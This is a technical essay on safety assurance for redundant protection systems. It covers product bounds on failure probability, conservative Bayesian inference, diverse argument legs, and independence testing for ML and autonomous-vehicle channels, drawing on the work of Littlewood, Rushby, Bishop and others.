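| Bound on the system's pfd | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying the two average beliefs gives a failure probability of about 1 in 84,000. The correct average, in the bottom right of the table, is more than eight times higher, because almost all the risk comes from the scenario in which both channels are bad. The difference is a covariance, as in the difficulty model, but it measures how the assessor's beliefs vary together instead of how difficulty varies between demands.

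Testing A for longer would help rule out the bad scenario, but only if the people who wrote the tests did not share the misunderstanding.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared causes, such as a misread requirement or a common sensor, are the only sound reason for doubts about channels A and B to be linked. They think that learning some demands are hard for A should not change confidence that B is perfect. Zhao and colleagues, who include Littlewood, later argued instead that if A fails, the assessor may conclude that the whole problem is difficult and become less confident in B. The later view is more convincing, because a difficult problem gives B's developers more opportunities to make a mistake. A complete proof of B weakens the link but does not remove it, because a difficult problem is also harder to specify.

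Littlewood and Rushby deal with linked doubts by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared cause defeats both channels completely. The bound then becomes approximately

*C* + pfd(A) × pnp(B)

They take *C* as 1 in 100,000, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000 for A and a pnp of 1 in 100 for B, the system's bound is 2 in 100,000. Better channels could at most halve it. If both figures were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000.

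This method suits an assessor who considers a shared fault very unlikely. It can't handle doubts as large as those in the table, because assigning the whole 10% to *C* would give a bound worse than 1 in 10.

### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a method that doesn't require estimating how doubts about the two channels are linked. The assessor makes a separate claim about each channel and states a confidence in each claim. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that channel A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that channel B's probability of non-perfection (pnp) is below 1 in 100. If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below 1 in 10 million. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 10% (5% + 5%), however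 the doubts are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident in the claim about the system.

The rule is simple and safe, but its result can be misread as a failure rate. For the table above, the rule gives at least 80% confidence that the system's pfd is no worse than 1 in 10 million. The pfd averaged over the assessor's beliefs is about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher, because the confidence statement leaves out how high the pfd could be if it exceeds that bound.

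Bounding the average is harder. With the two 95% claims alone, Littlewood and Povyakalo can show only that the average is below about 5%, since in the remaining 5% of cases A might always fail and B might be imperfect. The assessor can improve this greatly by ruling out extreme values. Being certain that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and B's pnp below 1 in 10 reduces the bound to about 5 in a million. (The paper prints 1 in 100,000, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

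They also give a rule for assessors who can say how widely their beliefs about each channel are spread. Adding one standard deviation to each channel's average failure probability before multiplying always gives a safe upper bound on the system's average failure probability. In the two-scenario example, the bound is about 1 in 6,000, reasonably close to the correct 1 in 10,000.

Another of their bounds for the average does not hold. It assumes the two 95% claims and also that the assessor's average for each channel is no worse than the figure claimed. The resulting bound is 2 in a million. But an assessor can meet all these conditions and still allow a 4 in a million chance that A always fails and B is imperfect, which alone adds 4 in a million to the average. Zhao and colleagues later published a different formula for this case, which gives about 3 in 10,000. A simpler argument gives a tighter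 bound of 1 in 100,000, the average for A, because adding B can't make the system miss more demands than A would alone.

Zhao and colleagues quote a reviewer who doubted that assessors would be more willing to state a few percentages than a complete set of beliefs, given the legal consequences of being wrong. They reply that stating a few percentages is still difficult but considerably easier, and that an assessor who can't state even those should decline to make a claim.

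### Nearly perfect channels

Successful tests do little to show that B is perfect. A channel that fails once in a billion demands will almost certainly pass ten million tests, just as a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues therefore define a channel as quasi-perfect if its pfd is no higher than some tiny value ε. If pnqp(B) is the probability that B does not meet this standard, the bound becomes

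pfd(system) ≤ ε × (1 − pnqp(B)) + pfd(A) × pnqp(B)

The first term is there because a quasi-perfect channel can still fail, and its rare failures might all occur on demands that defeat A.

In one of their illustrations, the assessor starts out fairly confident in B, ε is 1 in a million and A's pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. The two approaches then compare as follows:

| Tests of B without failure | Bound on the chance that B is not perfect | Bound on the chance that B is not quasi-perfect | System bound using perfection | System bound using quasi-perfection |
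|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7 in a million | 5.7 in a million |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.8 in a million | 3.5 in a million |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8% | About 1 in a million | 2.8 in a million | 1.0 in a million |

Quasi-perfection gives the lower system bound only in the last row, which requires ten million tests. Both bounds are valid, so an assessor can calculate both and use the lower one.

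The choice of ε also limits the system pfd that can be claimed. For a reactor that expects two demands a year for 50 years, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. But if A's pfd is also 1 in 10,000, the bound for the system is 1 in 10,000, no lower than for A alone. To support a system claim of 1 in 100,000, ε has to be smaller than that.

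### Guards that intervene when they should not

So far, failure has meant missing a hazard. In a 1-out-of-2 system, either channel can also stop the plant when nothing is wrong, and the other channel can't prevent it. A channel can miss a hazard only when one occurs, which may be only once a year, but it can intervene needlessly at any moment of normal operation.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess a guard twice. Let pnp₁ be the chance that it could ever miss a violation and pnp₂ the chance that it could ever intervene needlessly. The two can differ widely: a guard that keeps the brakes on permanently never misses a hazard. For a primary system that runs continuously under a guard, the risk per hour is at most

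*c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *F*ₐ × pnp₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *F*ᵦ × pnp₂)

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of a missed violation and of a needless intervention, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates at which shared parts, such as a common sensor, cause each. *F*ₐ is how often the primary system violates a safety limit, and *F*ᵦ is how often the guard would intervene needlessly if it had a fault that could make it do so.

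Suppose a drone's primary system would leave the permitted airspace once in 1,000 hours. A guard with a pnp₁ of 1 in 1,000 reduces this to at most once in a million hours on average, apart from failures of shared parts. How low pnp₂ must be depends on how serious the consequences of needless interventions are. If they are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby think pnp₂ may have to be as low as 1 in a million. This requirement can be relaxed if testing shows that even a faulty guard would rarely intervene needlessly.

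In May 1997, monitoring software endangered American Airlines Flight 903 by intervening needlessly. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling rapidly from side to side. The software was designed to reject roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible and treat them as a sign of a failed data connection, so it reset the connection. The pilots' main instruments went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The software worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of a failed connection.

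Suppressing alarms can be just as dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. This would have revealed the problem earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

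Both cases limit the assurance a low pnp provides. Perfect software can check a property that only roughly matches the real hazard, and the match may be good on one occasion and poor on another. The assessor therefore has to treat that match as a question of reliability, with its own failure rate.

For ML monitors, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: the hazard the monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the performance the system loses. These are hard to measure on the road because an intervention changes what happens next. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary (Salako and Muhammad, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). Assessors have to use the earlier sensor data to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the answer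 depends on the simulation.

They also show why a log should record which kind of error occurred, since a vaguer log can support a more optimistic claim about the same monitor. In their example, a monitor makes its first error after a long run without any. If the log records only "a failure", the assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes. If, for example, the log records a false alarm, an assessor with the same limited prior beliefs might never regain it, because those beliefs don't rule out that a good monitor almost never raises false alarms.

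### Where ML fits into the bound

An ML primary system can serve as channel A, because A needs only a measured failure rate. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) concludes that statistical guarantees are the realistic aim for such systems, because uncertainty about the environment makes absolute guarantees infeasible. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a suitable rate for a learned detector, the long-run frequency of wrong responses to random images from its input space. This rate can serve as A's pfd only if each kind of image is as common in the tests as in operation.

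The assessor must also avoid counting one demand many times. A car approaching a pedestrian may record a hundred images of the same person in the same light, and a detector that misses the person in one image is likely to miss them in the next. Zhao and colleagues define a demand on a reactor as the whole sequence of events from the departure from safe operation to the shutdown, and warn against counting each control cycle separately. By the same logic, the car's whole approach to the pedestrian is one demand. A test set of a million images from 5,000 approaches therefore contains 5,000 demands, enough to support a pfd of about 1 in 1,000 if the system handles every one safely.

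An ML guard can't take the place of channel B, because a claim of perfection requires a near-complete understanding of the component, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for ML. Salako and Muhammad start from the belief that a learned classifier is certain to be imperfect, and cite a comparison in which 16 pedestrian detectors made persistent errors across six datasets. With a pnp of 1, the bound is the pfd of A alone, even though the guard may well prevent accidents.

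Quasi-perfection does not solve the problem. It takes about 460,000 demands without a failure to show by testing alone, with 99% confidence, that an ML guard's pfd is below 1 in 100,000. If the target for the system is also 1 in 100,000, a guard that passed this test would meet it without a second channel.

Littlewood and Povyakalo say that none of their results apply when the assessor can claim only a pfd for each channel. Zhao and colleagues have seen people try to get around this in safety arguments by overstating both pfds and then multiplying them, on the theory that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. They know of no way to justify this. In the 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, multiplication understated the joint failure rate about 35-fold, and an assessor cannot know in advance whether a given amount of pessimism will offset an error that large. Overstating the figures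 is legitimate when one is a pfd and the other a pnp, because the product of two conservative values is then a conservative bound.

An analyst also can't claim that a conventional guard is perfect if it relies on a local model built by ML perception. The pnp covers the whole channel, including that model, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model. *Safe AI* (2022) assumes that everything except the ML perception unit may be perfect. This assumption helps an analyst trace a failure back to perception, but it doesn't allow the analyst to apply the product bound, because the other parts depend on perception and can't replace it.

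Designers can still get credit for an ML guard by treating it and the ML primary system together as channel A. They test the two as one unit and count a failure only when the combination lets a hazard through. Suppose the unit handles 4,600 representative demands without a failure, which supports a pfd below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If a conventional backup with its own sensors has a pnp below 1 in 100, also with 99% confidence, the assessor can claim a system pfd below 1 in 100,000 with at least 98% confidence. This claim holds only if the assessor has allowed for shared causes in both figures. The joint test already includes any overlap between the two ML components' failures, so nobody has to estimate it separately.

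## When do tests, proofs and operating experience count as separate evidence?

Every pfd and pnp in the product bound rests on evidence, such as a series of tests, a proof or a record of safe operation. An assessor often has several kinds of evidence for the same claim, but the doubts left by each kind can overlap, just as the failures of two channels can.

Safety engineers call each separate line of argument and evidence for a claim an argument leg. Suppose a test and a proof, taken alone, each leave 10% doubt about a claim. If the claim can be false only when both legs have gone wrong, the remaining doubt ranges from 0%, if the legs never go wrong together, to 10%, if they always do. It is 1% only if the doubts are independent.

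### What each leg takes for granted

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, divide each leg of an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that connect the two. If the claim is that a protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000, the evidence in a test leg might be 4,603 failure-free demands. These give 99% confidence in the claim, on the assumption that the test demands are representative of real ones and independent of each other. An assessor who is only 99% sure of that assumption has about 2% doubt about the claim instead of 1%. Further failure-free testing reduces the statistical part of that doubt, but not the 1% that concerns the assumption.

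The evidence in a proof leg is a mathematical proof that the program matches its formal specification. The proof leaves no statistical doubt about that match, but the leg also depends on the assumption that the specification describes what the plant needs.

Suppose that each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that a valid test still leaves 10% statistical doubt. Testing alone then supports the claim with 81% confidence, and the proof alone with 90%. The confidence from two legs depends on how likely it is that both assumptions are false:

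| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two test legs | Confidence from a test leg and a proof leg |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 90.0% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood give most of these figures, and the rest follow from their formulas. They cautiously treat two valid tests as no stronger than one, so two test legs never exceed 90%. In the bottom row, the two legs together are no stronger than the better leg alone.

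Bloomfield and Littlewood expect the assumptions behind tests and proofs to be linked in practice. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real operation, they have reason to think that they misunderstood the plant, and so to doubt their formal specification as well. Physicists have made similar mistakes. Research cited by Bloomfield and Littlewood found that scientists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, despite repeated experiments and independent review.

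A designer can choose the second leg of a safety argument to make up for a known weakness in the first. For example, testers can judge the results against the original engineering requirements instead of the formal specification, so that a test might reveal a mistake in the specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that people may understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of designs, which would make this kind of forced diversity more believable for arguments. But a leg that assumes less will usually need more evidence.

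The legs of the argument also depend on each other's results. A single relevant failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults, leaving the assessor with only the test leg.

### How a successful proof can lower confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a test leg and a proof leg as a Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain facts influence each other. These facts include the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), whether the specification is correct, and whether the test oracle, which decides if a test result is right, is itself correct. In one reasonably plausible example, adding a successful proof reduced the doubt to a third, but with other starting beliefs it left the assessor less confident.

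The reason is that a wrong specification can make a proof easier to pass. Littlewood and Wright make the pessimistic assumption that every system passes verification against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 similar projects produce the following programs:

| | Fault-free | Small faults, but within the pfd target | Dangerous |
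|---|---|---|---|
| Specification correct (900 projects) | 270 | 630 | 0 |
| Specification wrong (100 projects) | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose also that the testers share any misunderstanding in the specification, so all 1,000 programs pass their tests. An assessor who knows only that a program has passed should think there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, because 50 of the 1,000 are.

Now the engineers try to prove each program correct. The proof fails for the 630 programs that have small faults and a correct specification. It succeeds for the 270 fault-free programs and for all 100 with a wrong specification. Of the 370 programs that now have both a successful test and a successful proof, 50 are dangerous. The doubt has risen to 13.5% because the proof removed many programs that were good enough and none of the dangerous ones.

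Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. My example assumes that many programs are slightly faulty but acceptable, and that the tests have the same blind spot as the proof. Still, it shows why an assessor should ask how easily a bad system could have produced the same favourable result. Having other people check the specification against the hazards would directly address the 100 misunderstood projects, which a second proof from the same specification cannot do.

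### Methods that find different faults

Verification also makes a system safer by finding faults that engineers can then remove. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) adapts the difficulty model to describe how hard each fault is for a method to find.

Suppose that a program has two equally common types of fault. Testing misses 10% of the first type and 90% of the second, so it misses half of all faults. A second round of similar testing leaves 41% of the faults, more than the 25% that would remain if it also missed half of those left, because most of the faults that survive the first round are of the type that testing usually misses. Suppose that a code review also misses half of all faults, but misses 90% of the first type and 10% of the second. One round of testing and one review together leave only 9%.

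A method that misses more faults on average can therefore be the better choice for the second round. A review that misses 90% of the first type of fault and 30% of the second misses 60% overall. But when it follows a round of testing, only 18% of the faults remain, less than half as many as a second round of testing would leave.

These percentages are invented, and developers rarely know the real figures for their own project. Seeding a program with known faults can give a rough idea of what each method misses, provided the seeded faults resemble real ones.

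### Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can combine confidence from analysis with operating experience in a single calculation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses CBI to bound the chance of a mishap over a limited period of future operation.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no fault that could cause a mishap, and the system has then run for *n* hours without one. The chance of a mishap in the next *n* hours can be bounded as follows:

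1. The assessor assumes nothing about how often the system would fail if it did have a fault. Let *x* be the unknown chance that a faulty system gets through *n* hours safely.
2. A fault-free system always gets through. The overall chance of *n* safe hours is therefore 0.95 + 0.05*x*.
3. The chance that the system is faulty, survives the first *n* hours and fails in the next *n* is 0.05 × *x* × (1 − *x*).
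4. Dividing the result of step 3 by the result of step 2 gives the chance of a mishap in the next *n* hours, given that the first *n* were safe:

0.05*x*(1 − *x*) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

5. The assessor uses the value of *x* that makes this chance as large as possible.

For the next 10*n* hours, (1 − *x*) becomes (1 − *x*¹⁰), because a faulty system would have to survive ten more periods. The table shows the results for four values of *x*:

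| Chance that a faulty system survives the first *n* hours | Chance of a mishap in the next *n* hours | Chance of a mishap in the next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 79% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The worst cases are about 1.3% for the next *n* hours and 3.6% for the next 10*n*. They occur at intermediate failure rates, because a system that fails very often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next period too. Uncertainty about the failure rate can't make the bound any worse, because the result would be a weighted average of the results for single rates.

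The bound stays below 5%, the assessor's original doubt that the system is fault-free, however long the period being predicted. Long predictions therefore depend mostly on the original belief. Bishop and colleagues calculate how confident the assessor must be at the start that the system is fault-free to reach 95% confidence that no mishap will occur. The starting confidence must be 82% for a future period as long as the past operation, 92% for one five times as long, and about 95% for one a hundred times as long. For a period one twenty-fifth as long, 7% is enough.

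Assessors need to avoid counting evidence twice. If developers used the first thousand hours of operation to convince themselves that the system was fault-free, the assessor can't use the same hours to update that belief.

The original belief may also be too optimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments*, cite the 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong. In slides for a workshop on dependable computing, Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt matters. If an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is 1 in 10 million, and gives the other 10% to a chance of 1 in 100, the average chance of a mishap is about 1 in 1,000.

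Strigini suggests adding a separately supported backup claim, such as that the chance is no worse than 1 in 10,000 even if the main argument is wrong. If the assessor could be certain of the backup claim, the average would fall to about 1 in 100,000. The backup claim must not depend on the same assumptions as the main one, because both would be in doubt if those assumptions were wrong.

A strong starting belief in the safety of an ML system is hard to justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proposes basing it on a conventional safety subsystem that doesn't rely on the vehicle's ML. Verifying such a subsystem therefore also makes the operating record more useful. Without a very safe subsystem, road testing remains a slow way to show that a vehicle meets a safety target. Bishop and colleagues report that showing with 95% confidence that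 a vehicle is as safe as the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Starting with 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than that reduces the distance to 69 million miles.

CBI in this form also assumes that demands are unrelated and that the failure rate stays constant. A car that drives the same easy route every day can build up a long safe record that is weak evidence of its safety on other roads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends CBI to cases where the assessor suspects that results are linked, and finds that observing some failures can allow confidence in a reliability target to grow towards certainty. Failures can help because a long unbroken run of successes may only mean that the tests keep repeating each other.

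### Using safe operation to justify more operation

Many companies start with a few self-driving vehicles and add more as these prove safe. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping, and use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to calculate how quickly a fleet can grow. They define a confidence horizon as the amount of future operation over which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. With 92% confidence that the system is fault-free and a 5% limit on the chance of a mishap, the horizon is about five times the amount of operation completed so far.

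For a fixed fleet, two safe months therefore support another ten. The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet, because each month contains more driving than the last. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the horizon is about 1.45 times as long as the time since production began.

In one of their examples, five vehicles operate in a restricted setting for two years, and then ten more enter service every month. The horizon drops to ten months when production starts. If only three vehicles are added each month during the first year of production, the horizon never drops below 15.4 months. A regulator can use the same calculation to tell when a planned expansion is too fast.

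A serious objection to bootstrapping is that the public bears the risk while the company gathers its evidence, and an accident-free record provides no warning before the first accident. Supporters can reply that the calculation puts an upper bound on this risk in advance. If the original 92% confidence is justified, the chance that the system's faults ever cause a mishap is at most 8%, however many stages the expansion has. But the calculation assumes the 92% and can't show that it is justified. It also can't establish whether an 8% chance of a serious accident is acceptable.

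The first vehicles also have no operating record, so their use must be justified in another way, such as by keeping them on a closed track or having a safety driver. If a safety driver often intervenes, the accident-free hours are evidence that the car and driver are safe together, and may not apply to the car alone.

The autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman and his colleagues recommend monitoring safety continuously and combining accident records with leading indicators (signs of possible trouble, such as near misses). This could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. According to Bishop and colleagues, a major difficulty is establishing how such indicators relate to accidents. If a near miss leads to a software change, the assessor must also ask how much of the earlier record still applies.

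### What kinds of ML evidence have in common

A supplier of an ML component may offer five kinds of evidence. Held-out tests measure performance on examples the developers did not use for training. Simulation adds situations too rare or dangerous to arrange on the road. Formal robustness checks cover small changes to particular inputs. Track trials use the real vehicle under controlled conditions, and operating data come from actual use.

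A large amount of one kind of evidence can't simply make up for a lack of another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reported that Waymo's vehicles had covered more than 20 million autonomous miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation. An assessor couldn't add these distances together, because how informative a simulated mile is depends on how realistic the simulator is.

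Each pair of methods may also share a weakness:

| Pair | What they may share |
|---|---|
| Held-out tests and simulation | Object categories or labels, or one AI tool that wrote the test cases for both |
| Held-out tests and robustness checks | The same images and labels, so a check may only prove that a wrong answer is stable |
| Held-out tests and track trials | An ODD definition that leaves out the same weather or type of road |
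| Held-out tests and operating data | A labelling tool that misses the same people in both |
| Simulation and robustness checks | A simplified idea of how images vary, such as adding artificial noise |
| Simulation and track trials | One list of scenarios, or a simulator that engineers adjusted to match the track |
| Simulation and operating data | Recorded journeys that the simulator replays |
| Robustness checks and track trials | An ODD definition that limits which changes in lighting or distance either one covers |
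| Robustness checks and operating data | Images from operation that developers have already used to improve the component |
| Track trials and operating data | The same sensors, safety drivers and rules for what counts as a failure |

If every leg of a safety argument shares a weakness, adding more legs cannot reduce the doubt below the level that weakness causes. Suppose that five legs each leave 10% doubt, and that half of this doubt is the same 5% chance that the image labels are wrong. With two legs, the combined doubt is about 5.3%. With all five it is still slightly over 5%, although treating the legs as independent would give 1 in 100,000. Having another team relabel a sample of the images would strengthen this argument more than adding a sixth kind of test that uses the old labels.

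Held-out data also lose their value if developers keep using them. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will typically make only four or five errors on the test instead of the expected ten. Choosing that version and reporting its score would understate its error rate by about half. The effect is smaller if the versions share most of their errors. Testing the chosen version on a new set of images that nobody has used to make decisions avoids the problem.

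Tests run in different environments can also miss the same fault if one AI model wrote them. Suppose a model writes both the simulated braking scenarios and the program that scores the track trials. If in both it measures the distance to an obstacle from the car's roof sensor instead of its front bumper, a car can stop too close to the obstacle and still pass in simulation and on the track.

To find such links, an assessor can list the reasons for doubting each leg and compare the lists. Bloomfield and colleagues call these reasons defeaters in their templates for Dstl. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recorded failure. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as an unrealistic simulator. If the same undercutting defeater appears on two lists, the second leg can't remove that doubt. According to the templates,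 calculating an overall confidence from such doubts is a research topic, and the judgement is likely to be qualitative in many cases.

### What the golf-cart trials found

The TIGARS golf cart shows how a different kind of test can reveal new problems. Bloomfield and colleagues tested its software with artificial sensor data from ViViD, a fully virtual simulator. They also tested it in the laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers in front of a printed panel showing a person or a car.

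Three problems came to light only in the laboratory: the cart misread the printed car, came to a full stop after a single braking signal, and missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot. It detected the car so poorly that tests involving another vehicle were almost impossible. The ViViD tests had concentrated on the control algorithm, which did not cause these problems. They arose because the off-the-shelf equipment and its surroundings did not behave as the team had assumed.

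Some of ViViD's results were also hard to trust. Its lidar simulation was too slow at full detail, so the team used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. The simulator needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, and the delay accumulated. Its timing also varied between runs, so the same test could give different results on unchanged software. This is a particular problem for regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

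Because the laboratory was small, the team reduced the speeds and distances, and the cart's distance measurements then varied widely. The team also moved one obstacle to where the lidar could detect it, which let them continue the braking test. After that change, a pass was not evidence that the cart would stop for an obstacle in the original position. According to the lidar log, the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, even after the move.

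Both settings showed large variations in the distances calculated from the stereo images. This agreement is useful evidence because the two settings had different faults, and neither set of faults is likely to explain the result. The team concluded that the distance calculation needed improvement.

However, both sets of trials started from the same list of hazards. The team took the normal scenarios from the design specification and the failure scenarios from one safety analysis, then decided which scenarios each setting could reproduce. If the analysis had overlooked a hazard, neither set of trials would have been designed to test for it.

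### Recent attempts to combine the evidence

Reusing operational evidence is one of the few recent topics for which researchers give numbers. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses CBI to carry over evidence when an autonomous vehicle moves to a new operating domain. Its example starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle's safety. A second input, set at 0.9, reflects the expectation that the new domain is no harder than the old one. The paper bases this figure on adverse scenarios being less common in the new domain (9%) than in the old one (14%).

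After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new domain, the assessor's confidence is 84.4% if there is no earlier evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises it to about 89.9%. Further evidence from the old domain makes little difference, because the assessor still can't be sure that it applies to the new one.

This is a reasonable way to give old evidence some credit without treating it as new. The weak point is the figure of 0.9. Adverse scenarios could be rarer in the new domain but harder, for example if it has less rain but much denser fog. The vehicle might then be less safe there, and the 1,000 earlier successes would be falsely reassuring.

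*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) studied part of an argument that an advanced AI system could not be misused for cyberattacks. The claims in that part all had to be true, and the paper treated them as independent. Confidence in such an argument falls quickly as claims are added. If ten independent claims are each 99% certain, the probability that all of them are true is only about 90%. According to the paper, high confidence in the individual claims is likely to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future. The paper suggests that diverse sub-arguments might help but leaves them for later study.

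*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method for calculating confidence through the structure of an assurance case, including where diverse evidence, such as testing and static analysis (examining code without running it), supports the same claim. The method makes it easier to see how confidence in the top claim depends on the claims below it, but somebody still has to estimate how far the doubts about the two kinds of evidence overlap.

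*Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (Standish, 2020) presents a tool that helps decision makers choose a mixture of evidence for conventional defence software, taking cost and time into account. The tool combines expert judgements using fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. In defence case studies, Standish found that diverse evidence could achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach. This may help an organisation decide which evidence to collect when the usual development records are missing. The tool doesn't provide a failure probability, so an assessor couldn't use its result as a pfd or pnp in the product bound.

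## Can independence be measured, and does it survive retraining?

A developer with two ML channels can't use the product bound, because they can't claim that either channel might be perfect. They could instead test whether the channels fail independently, but for reliable channels this takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly. Retraining either channel can also change how their failures overlap, so the result may not apply to the next version.

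### How many demands a test of independence needs

Suppose two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million demands. A tester runs both on the same 10,000 demands and sees no joint failure. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate expected under independence.

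The test is weak because only the demands on which one channel fails can show whether the other fails with it. In 10,000 demands, channel A fails about ten times. Even if channel B works on all ten, its true failure rate on such demands could still be about a quarter. Under independence it would be only 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 failures of A, or about three million demands.

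| Demands without a joint failure | Joint failure rate shown at 95% confidence | Highest correlation still possible | Chance that an independent pair passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 99% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 | 74% |
| 1,500,000 | 2 in a million | 0.001 | 22% |

In the longest of these tests, even a pair with independent failures would probably fail together at least once, and the tester would then have to test for longer. A test can show only that the joint rate is close to 1 in a million, not that it is exactly that.

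Strong dependence is much easier to detect. If the failures were independent, a test of 10,000 demands would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing two or more joint failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the same test would produce about five on average. Weak dependence usually goes undetected. A correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures eleven times as common as they would be under independence, but the test still has a 90% chance of producing none.

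Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by calculating how much data it takes to show that the correlation itself is low. The joint failure rate stays near *p*² only if the correlation is no larger than *p*, the failure probability of one channel. In the best case, where the true and measured correlations are both zero, showing this takes about *z*²/*p*² demands, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the pair above, that is about 3.8 million demands. The formula is only a rough approximation for such rare failures, but it shows that testing the channels separately saves nothing once the tester has to prove that they are independent.

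They also estimate the cost for a self-driving car, using safety factors they chose themselves. In the most favourable case, directly showing that the car's perception is safe enough takes 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames, which would cost about 1.2 trillion euros at their lowest price for labelling. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million frames (about 40 million euros), but with a correlation of only 0.01 between the channels, the number is about 37 billion (about 29 billion euros).

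### Mobileye's "True Redundancy"

Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has based a validation plan on this kind of saving. Its design has a camera subsystem and a radar–lidar subsystem, each of which builds its own complete model of the surroundings and can drive a car alone. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating a subsystem takes tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges all its sensors into one model. Mobileye describes the probability that both subsystems miss a critical object as "the product" of their individual probabilities. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

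In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020) sets a goal of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. If each of two subsystems fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is better than the goal. Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye.

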